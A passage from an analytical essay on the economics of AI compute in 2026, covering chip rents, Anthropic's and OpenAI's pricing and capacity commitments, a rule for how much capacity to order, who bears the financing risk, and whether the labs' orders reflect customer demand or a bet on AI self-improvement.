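Demand would therefore gain on capacity by a factor of about 2.9 each year. With the highest estimate of demand and the lowest estimate of capacity, demand was already eight times capacity. With the lowest estimate of demand and the highest of capacity, capacity was 100 times demand, and demand would need more than four years to catch up. These estimates are good evidence that demand is gaining on capacity, but weak evidence of when it will overtake it. Gains in model efficiency can delay that date by letting smaller models replace larger ones, or bring it forward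 by making more uses worth paying for.

### Objections to Patel's forecast

The weakest part of Patel's argument is the assumption that revenue will keep growing tenfold a year. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter, which is about 4.4-fold a year. At that rate, if compute grows threefold a year, each unit of compute has to earn only about 1.5 times as much after a year. Mowshowitz thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter, so one slower quarter doesn't show that Patel's assumption is wrong.

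Labs also have more room to serve customers than Patel suggests. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If demand were strong enough, doubling that share could roughly double its revenue without any new chips. Research would suffer, but a lab might accept that if it faced rents ten times higher.

Cheap open-weight models are a strong argument against ever-higher margins but a weaker one against higher chip rents. Ornn Data (2026) estimates in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. This limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. Open-weight models don't necessarily make chips cheaper, though, because they run on chips too. SemiAnalysis named their popularity as one reason rents rose in the spring.

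The supply of compute can respond to high prices faster than factories can expand, because existing chips can move to more valuable work. BCG cites a finding that some companies use as little as 5 percent of the capacity of the GPUs they rent or own. High rents give those companies good reason to share or sublet their GPUs, as some start-ups now seem to be doing. This can happen within weeks, but each idle chip can be added to the supply only once, and many scattered chips can't replace one large connected cluster.

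New chips will also add to the supply. Parekh quotes a JPMorgan estimate that manufacturers will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, 43 percent more than the 16.3 million in 2026. If each chip were also 1.4 times as fast, the computing power shipped would double. That could easily lower rents if demand slowed, but it would not keep up with demand growing tenfold.

Customers' behaviour in late 2026 also counts against the prediction that expensive chips favour the best model. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model could do much of the work. Patel could reply that the labs had not yet passed the higher rents on to customers.

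The rents for SpaceX's chips help test Patel's forecast. When he wrote, Google was paying about twice the spot price, the rate for chips available immediately without a long contract. He took this to mean that large, secure clusters were especially scarce. By late November the B200 cost $9.52 an hour and the B300 $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Google's $11.50 was then only 6 to 21 percent higher. The market had moved up towards Google's price, as Patel expected, but small renters no longer had to pay SpaceX more than its largest customers did. Rents have risen a lot since the spring, but nothing so far suggests a tenfold increase.

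### Scarcity, market power or strategy

A high price or a strict usage limit can have several causes. Chips may be scarce, which makes serving another customer expensive. The lab may have market power because no rival sells anything as good. Or it may be turning customers away to keep chips for research. A lab that instead wants to win users before the leader's position becomes permanent will charge them less.

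| Cause | What one would expect to see | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | Prices rise with rents, and limits ease when new chips arrive | Labs imposed limits in the spring, but cut prices while rents rose |
| Market power | High margins, with cuts when a close rival appears | Anthropic's margin was about 85 percent, and both labs cut prices in quick succession |
| Keeping chips for research | Limits on customers even when more chips are available to rent | Anthropic protected its research compute, but also cut prices and gave up some H200s |
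| Winning users | Prices below those that would earn the most now | Both labs cut prices, but their aims are hard to prove |

Scarcity is the best explanation for the limits and outages in spring. Demand for Claude had jumped, compute rental prices were rising, and Anthropic was bidding for almost any large cluster it could find. But Anthropic also caused part of the shortage by reserving a minimum amount of compute for research. One could separate the two causes by looking at what it did when a new data centre opened. If it relaxed its limits at once, the problem had been a lack of chips. If it gave nearly all the new capacity to researchers while customers were still waiting, it was putting research first.

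Market power explains the list prices better than scarcity does. Anthropic's margin was reportedly about 40 percent in 2025, and scarcity alone would not raise it to 85 percent, because a lab that only passed on high compute rents would earn no more per dollar of compute than before. The increase would be consistent with Anthropic's models having become better than most alternatives, and the price cuts that followed with rivals having caught up. The margin on a single model before and after a close competitor's release would be better evidence, but neither lab publishes it.

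The labs probably also wanted to win users, but for ordinary reasons. OpenAI had grown slowly early in the year and hoped lower prices would help, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) adds that both companies needed to show investors a sustainable business before selling shares. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its bills for compute continue, which is another reason to keep them happy. A belief that the race will soon be decided could lead to the same price cuts, but the cuts are poor evidence of that belief because these ordinary reasons could also explain them.

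The 50,000 H200s are slightly better evidence against that belief. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 50,000 equal roughly 4 percent of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. A lab that expected every extra chip to help it win permanently might have kept them at any price it could afford. But Anthropic was also adding newer chips and may have found better ones for the money.

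## How much capacity to buy, and who bears the risk

Anthropic could give up its 50,000 H200s fairly easily because the lease was about to end. But for most of their compute, labs sign contracts a year or more before they can use the chips, then pay for five to twenty years. A lab that orders too little has to turn customers away and do less research, while one that orders too much may be unable to pay.

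### Ordering before demand is known

Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Its leases on Broadcom's equipment last five years, and some contracts for power and buildings last 20. The company commits to a building first and chooses the chips later, which delays the most expensive decision. But it still has to pay rent on the building, and a gas plant built for one data centre needs someone to buy its power for decades.

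Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. According to Kahn, they had committed to about $10.8 billion of future spending by June 2026. Anthropic's own minimum purchase commitments were then $265.6 billion, about 25 times as much.

In February 2026, Patel asked Dario Amodei why he didn't buy far more compute when he expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners within a year or two. Amodei answered that he was confident about the technology but not about how soon customers would pay for it. He said trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after such AI arrives, or possibly even five.

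He gave the example of Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that pace, it would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion by December 2027. Anthropic could therefore order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting then, for a total of $5 trillion. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save the company. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the annual bill.

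Patel objected that a lab could use such capable AI for its own research, and that the extra compute would matter if a competitor had bought it. Amodei agreed there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. Suppose buying the extra compute raises a lab's chance of winning from 30 to 40 percent if it survives, but creates a 25 percent chance of bankruptcy. Its overall chance of winning is then 0.75 × 40 percent, or 30 percent, the same as without the extra compute.

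The argument applies much less to companies that profit from other businesses. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) lists planned capital spending for 2026 of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, and as much as $135 billion at Meta. If these companies order too early, their shareholders lose money but the companies survive. If chips decide the race, Google and Meta can survive being wrong about the date, while OpenAI and Anthropic may not.

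Demand in 2026 grew almost as fast as Amodei had been afraid to count on. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up 47 percent from the second. Another quarter of growth at that rate would bring annualized revenue to about $100 billion.

Anthropic had ordered too little compute for this, and the $5 billion it spent on expensive short-term compute helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. But the quarter also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion. The visible cost of ordering too little was therefore high but not dangerous, which supports Amodei's caution. The accounts don't show how many customers went elsewhere.

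### A rule for how much to order

A newsagent has a similar problem when ordering papers that nobody will want tomorrow. The standard solution is to keep ordering until the chance of meeting all demand equals:

cost of being short ÷ (cost of being short + cost of being over)

A company that buys one unit of capacity too few loses the profit that unit would have earned, and a company that buys one too many wastes money on it. The best amount to buy is the amount at which the expected gain from one more unit equals the expected waste.

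For example, if a lab has a 40 percent margin, the compute it needs for $1 of sales costs 60 cents. The lab loses 40 cents of profit for each $1 of demand it can't serve, and 60 cents for each $1 of sales it bought compute for but didn't make. It should therefore order enough to meet all demand 40 percent of the time (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6)), which is the 40th percentile of demand. With an 80 percent margin, it should order up to the 80th percentile. A lab with higher margins should order more even if it has no interest in a race.

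Suppose each missing unit also costs the lab 60 cents in the race, because the customer goes to a rival and helps pay for the rival's next data centre. At a 40 percent margin, each missing unit then costs the lab a dollar in total, and the lab should aim for about the 63rd percentile (1.0 ÷ 1.6).

To turn percentiles into orders, suppose the middle forecast of demand is 100 units, with about a one in six chance that demand is more than double that and the same chance that it is less than half:

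| Case | Percentile of demand | Units to order |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent margin | 40th | 84 |
| 40 percent margin, plus a race value of 60 cents | 63rd | 125 |
| 80 percent margin | 80th | 179 |

In this example, doubling the margin increases the order much more than adding the race value does. Anthropic's margin reportedly rose from about 40 percent in 2025 to about 85 percent in 2026, so ordinary profit could explain a very large increase in its orders.

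The rule leaves out several things that matter to a lab, including that researchers can use the capacity customers don't. If a spare unit is worth 30 cents in research, the cost of excess capacity falls from 60 cents a unit to 30, and the lab with a 40 percent margin should aim for the 57th percentile. If it is worth the full 60 cents, excess capacity costs nothing and the rule sets no limit. A belief in a decisive stage would matter most here, because it raises the value a lab places on spare chips. Amodei replied to Patel that research has diminishing returns, so the next $20 billion is worth much less to a lab already spending $50 billion on research.

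A lab can also rent chips at short notice, as Anthropic did. If rented chips cost twice the usual price, a lab with an 80 percent margin that runs short pays an extra 20 cents for each dollar of sales they support, the same amount it loses when it has too much capacity. It should then aim for the 50th percentile of forecast demand instead of the 80th, as long as there are enough chips to rent.

The rule's most serious omission is bankruptcy, because it gives a dollar of loss that ruins a company the same weight as any other dollar. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for roughly the 10th percentile of growth so that it can still pay its bills, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). In the example, the 10th percentile of demand is 41 units, but a lab that wants to survive demand that low can order more than 41 units,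 because each unit it sells brings in more than that unit's compute costs.

With a 40 percent margin, sales of 41 units pay for about 68 units of compute, fewer than the 84 the lab would otherwise order. With an 80 percent margin, the same sales pay for about 205 units, so even a very cautious lab could order the full 179. But if half of its compute goes to research, it can afford only about 103 units for customers. A lab with high margins is therefore at risk mainly because of its research spending, and salaries and other costs would add to that risk.

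### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Reports of Anthropic's commitments range from $321 billion to $901 billion because they count different things at different dates:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $321.4 billion | Leases it had signed by June 30 that had not yet begun |
| $542 to $567 billion | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimate of $125 to $150 billion for later capacity |
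| Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus leases on chips |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz's total from the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total on November 2 |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total on November 10 |

The second figure comes from Forlini's article, which dates the $417 billion of contracts to December 31, 2025. That date can't be right, because Global Data Center Hub gives $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases not yet begun at the end of 2025, or $105 billion at most. The $125 to $150 billion is for Google's TPU chips from 2028 to 2031, and Anthropic doesn't include it in its table of commitments.

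The October filing left the total blank. It listed $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and the $321.4 billion of leases at the end of June, plus about $245 billion of further obligations since. These add up to $832 billion, close to Mowshowitz's figure, but the categories overlap, so the sum counts some of the money twice. Anthropic's own total of $900.9 billion is the best one to use.

That total is spread over nearly two decades. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion in total before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). That would cover the first year's commitments without any revenue, but the commitments then average about $117 billion a year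 through 2030, which is 1.7 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

Some of these promises are much firmer than others. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can cancel only the parts of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft has failed to deliver. The $475 billion of cloud purchases also appears to include the full $120.5 billion that Anthropic could pay SpaceX through 2029, but Anthropic may never owe much of that money because either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

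### OpenAI's 30 gigawatts

OpenAI isn't publicly traded, so information about its plans comes from its own statements and leaks. In January 2025 it committed to securing 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2029. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced in April that the company had already passed that goal, and gave accelerating demand as the reason for building more.

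OpenAI planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. When it wrote to investors that month, it had identified a little over 8 of them, and a source told taekim that the company could see where another 14 would come from. That left nearly 8 gigawatts unaccounted for, four times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

The expected cost has since risen. In February, OpenAI told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, and by July it had raised this to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A presentation OpenAI prepared in July put the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan cautions that this figure covers "infrastructure" as well as compute, so part of the increase may reflect a change of definition.

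A rough calculation suggests that the original figure was always too low to pay for 30 gigawatts. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 as an illustration. If capacity grew steadily to 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and 30 at the end of 2030, OpenAI would use about 70 gigawatt-years from 2026 to 2030. Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt costs $10 to $15 billion a year. At that price, the plan would cost between $700 billion and $1.05 trillion. The later estimates may therefore be a more realistic budget for the same plan.

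All 30 gigawatts would cost $300 to $450 billion a year once they were running. The July presentation forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from about $36 billion in 2026. Even if OpenAI meets that forecast, compute could cost nearly as much as its total revenue, or more, unless it becomes cheaper. OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in between 2026 and 2030.

### Who loses if demand falls short

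If a lab has too much capacity, its shareholders lose first, because the lab has to pay its suppliers before shareholders get anything. Anthropic's shareholders also have little say in how much capacity it orders. Under Anthropic's November 17 amendment, a company that the founders control has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, though a separate trust can choose most of the board.

If the lab stops paying altogether, the losses fall on whoever bought the chips and buildings, which is rarely the lab. Anthropic, for example, spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026.

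Epoch AI describes how one of these arrangements works. Investors led by funds that the firm Apollo manages agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. It leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the payments to repay the debt. There are three groups of lenders:

- **A1, $6 billion:** they earn one percentage point more than on US government debt.
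- **A2, $24 billion:** they earn 5.75 percent.
- **B, $4.5 billion:** they earn 8.5 percent, because they get their money back only after the other two groups.

Broadcom guarantees the A1 and A2 debt up to a reported $29 billion. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange to sell the equipment and cover what the A lenders are still owed. Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding, and the equipment had to be sold:

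| Sale price of the equipment | Broadcom pays | A lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent of the debt | Nothing | Nothing | $3.45 billion |
| Half of the debt | $12.75 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

Actual losses would probably be smaller, because the lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as equipment arrives and Anthropic repays it over time. But the example shows that lenders who accept a low interest rate are relying mostly on Broadcom, which guarantees all but 13 percent of the debt.

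The buildings have a similar arrangement. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. Fluidstack will rent the data centres and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, lenders still asked for 7.75 percent interest, probably because construction could run late and Google's promise has limits.

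OpenAI's suppliers carry similar risks. Lilly (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* that Nvidia agreed to guarantee the financing of land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 gigawatts of a campus in Ohio. SoftBank's SB Energy will own the site and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, with the first capacity due in 2028. In return, Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment there.

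Other suppliers are borrowing heavily to build capacity for their customers. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！* that Oracle has contracts with OpenAI for 6 gigawatts, most of which is still in development. Oracle's outstanding orders from all customers total $638 billion, and it planned to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders to help pay for its expansion. CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, spent $5.7 billion more than it took in in one quarter. Amazon and Google are in a stronger position because they have large profits from other businesses, but both also own shares in Anthropic and would lose an investment as well as a customer if it failed.

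All these losses depend on why the lab can't pay. If Anthropic failed because a rival had better models, that rival would want Anthropic's chips, and the equipment might sell for close to what the lenders were owed. If the whole industry had ordered too many chips, few companies would want more. Broadcom, Google and Nvidia might then have to pay on several guarantees at once, just as their own sales fell. Power plants would be even harder to reuse, since a 20-year contract outlasts several generations of chips.

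Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on labs' growth, noting that lenders had backed a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. This is good evidence of how lenders act when revenue is rising fast and large suppliers are willing to guarantee the debt, but weaker evidence of how they would act in a downturn.

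### How investors have judged the bet

Investors became more nervous in the autumn. The Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent on November 5. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, and feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

Two weeks later they paid $81 billion for Anthropic's shares. The share price fell below the original $83 within a week, but by December 4 it was 45 percent above $83, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts Anthropic's valuation at $1.5 trillion at the time of the sale, so the company was worth about $2.2 trillion by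 December 4.

OpenAI had a much worse autumn. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its target. 虎嗅's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) attributes this to a poor reception for GPT-6.2 and stronger competition. It adds that OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80 percent more than it had forecast early in the year. OpenAI had also cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had found only about $11 billion by November 6.

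OpenAI missed its target by the same 20 percent that would have ruined Anthropic in Amodei's example, but it was not close to bankruptcy. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for nearly three years at the 2026 rate. Its largest bills are also not yet due. Amodei's example assumed a lab that had committed all its expected revenue to compute and had no reserves. A lab can survive a large miss as long as it has cash or can raise more, so the greater danger is that revenue and investors' confidence fall together.

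When the news about OpenAI came out on December 4, its suppliers suffered most. Nvidia's shares fell about 8 percent and CoreWeave's 12 percent, while Anthropic's hardly moved. 凤凰网 reported that shares of energy companies and data centre contractors fell too. Part of the drop came from the Senate hearing of Nvidia's chief executive the day before, so it doesn't cleanly measure how much suppliers depend on OpenAI. But investors evidently saw OpenAI's problem as a bigger threat to its compute suppliers than to its main rival.

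Investors also don't seem to value labs mainly by their chips. OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a little over half of Anthropic's, even though it had plans for an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's higher revenue and smaller losses explain the difference better. An investor who thought compute would decide the race could still prefer Anthropic, but would have to believe it could eventually buy more chips.

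### Customer demand or a decisive stage

Customer demand could explain most of the capacity Anthropic has ordered, even though commitments of this size look like a bet on AI self-improvement and the company has told investors that its business depends on automating research.

Anthropic's commitments to buy capacity grew roughly in line with its revenue. From the end of 2025, the commitments rose at least 8.6-fold by November 2026, and annualized revenue rose about 7.5-fold by the third quarter. A lab that expected a decisive stage in 2027 should have tried to buy capacity before the revenue arrived. Anthropic may not have been able to borrow enough to do that, but Amodei told Patel that he was also choosing to hold back.

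The near-term bills don't require extraordinary growth either. Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the third quarter. If that share stayed the same, it would need about $122 billion of revenue to cover the $70.7 billion due in the following year. Sales would have to grow by about 25 percent a quarter, roughly half as fast as they had just grown. Anthropic will probably rent more compute, but a cautious company with no interest in self-improvement could have made the same commitments.

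OpenAI's plan is harder to explain by current demand because it involves years of large losses. Still, its 2030 forecast requires revenue to grow only about 1.8-fold a year, well below the three- to fourfold growth Todd estimated. An optimistic manager could have made that forecast in July without expecting AI to take over research. After two months of flat revenue, the forecast looks much less safe.

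The delivery dates also don't quite fit a race that ends soon. If AI can replace the best researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the Ohio campus will open too late to help OpenAI build that AI first. A lab sure of that date would pay almost anything for chips it could use at once and care little about power in the 2040s. Anthropic did pay high prices for immediate capacity, but it was also turning customers away, which could explain the purchases. The long contracts are only weak evidence that labs expect a longer race, since the companies building the power plants may refuse to build without them.

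OpenAI's next orders should be better evidence of whether it is buying chips to serve customers or to pursue self-improvement. When revenue is rising, a lab with either goal will buy more. If OpenAI's revenue stays flat and it keeps adding capacity mainly for research, customer demand will no longer be a good explanation. If it cuts its orders, it may have been building for customers all along, or it may have been unable to borrow the money to continue.
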